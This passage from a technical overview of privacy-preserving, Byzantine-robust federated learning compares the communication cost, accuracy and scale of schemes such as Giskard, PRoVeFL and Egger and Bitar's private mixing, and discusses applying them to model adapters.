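The busiest party's traffic grows with d(log n)³. Touat and colleagues calculated that, with ten questions and 10% of the parties Byzantine, it rises from 392 gigabytes with 1,000 parties to 1.99 terabytes with a million. With 20% Byzantine, it reaches 3.09 petabytes for a million parties, because the committees must be much larger.

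These figures are for a single coordinate, and transferring its 392 gigabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes 52 minutes. At that rate, an adapter with 4.2 million parameters would take more than 400 years. Giskard scales well with the number of parties but is far too slow for large models.

Giskard's accuracy tests ran without encryption. With 25 Byzantine parties among 100 and moderately heterogeneous data, its median reached 96% accuracy on handwritten digits under inner-product manipulation, but only 21% on CIFAR10. CAF, the strong aggregator described earlier, reached 59% on CIFAR10, but Touat and colleagues consider it too resource-intensive to run on secret-shared data.

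The noise provides differential privacy, which limits how much the result can reveal about any one party. Adding it to the count lowers accuracy less than having every party add noise to its own update. In a test with 11,850 parties, 24% of them Byzantine, Giskard reached 63% accuracy under inner-product manipulation with the weakest privacy setting, while CAF with noise in every update reached 16%.

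### Has any scheme reached hundreds of millions of parameters?

| Scheme | What the server learns | Rules | Growth with n and d | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRoVeFL, by Kasyap and colleagues | scaled differences between updates, or whole scaled updates with FLTrust | norm limits, Krum, trimmed mean, FLTrust | n²d for Krum, nd for FLTrust | 818,000 parameters |
| Projected check, by Qin and colleagues | lengths, similarities to the trusted update, weights | FLTrust | nk encrypted operations, nd numbers sent | 11.2 million parameters |
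| Private mixing, by Egger and Bitar | all pairwise distances | Krum, Multi-Krum | dn² numbers per client | 355 million parameters, with 5 numbers sent per round |
| Giskard, by Touat and colleagues | no server; all parties learn noisy counts | coordinate-wise median | d(log n)³ for the busiest party | image classifiers, without encryption |

Of the four schemes, only Egger and Bitar's has handled models with hundreds of millions of parameters, and it did so by sending five numbers per round instead of full updates.

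The projected check is the most promising for longer updates, because k does not have to grow with d. For 100 clients and k = 1,120, the encrypted multiplications would take about five minutes on one core at the tested key length, whatever the size of the model. A secure key might raise that to one to five hours, but the work can be split across many cores.

Adapters are already within the tested range, since the example adapter has 4.2 million parameters. But the projection only works on the adapter's matrices A and B separately, and comparing their products would require multiplying hidden values. Training only B, with the same fixed A for every client, avoids that multiplication.

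A simpler compromise is to use ordinary secure aggregation within small random groups and run a robust rule on the group averages. Touat and colleagues describe an earlier system, SHARE, that does this. With 100 clients in groups of five, the server receives 20 averages and can run Krum on them at normal speed, even for full updates. As with bucketing, grouping lowers the maximum number of Byzantine clients that Krum's proof covers, in this case from 48 to 8. Larger groups hide each client better but lower this maximum further.
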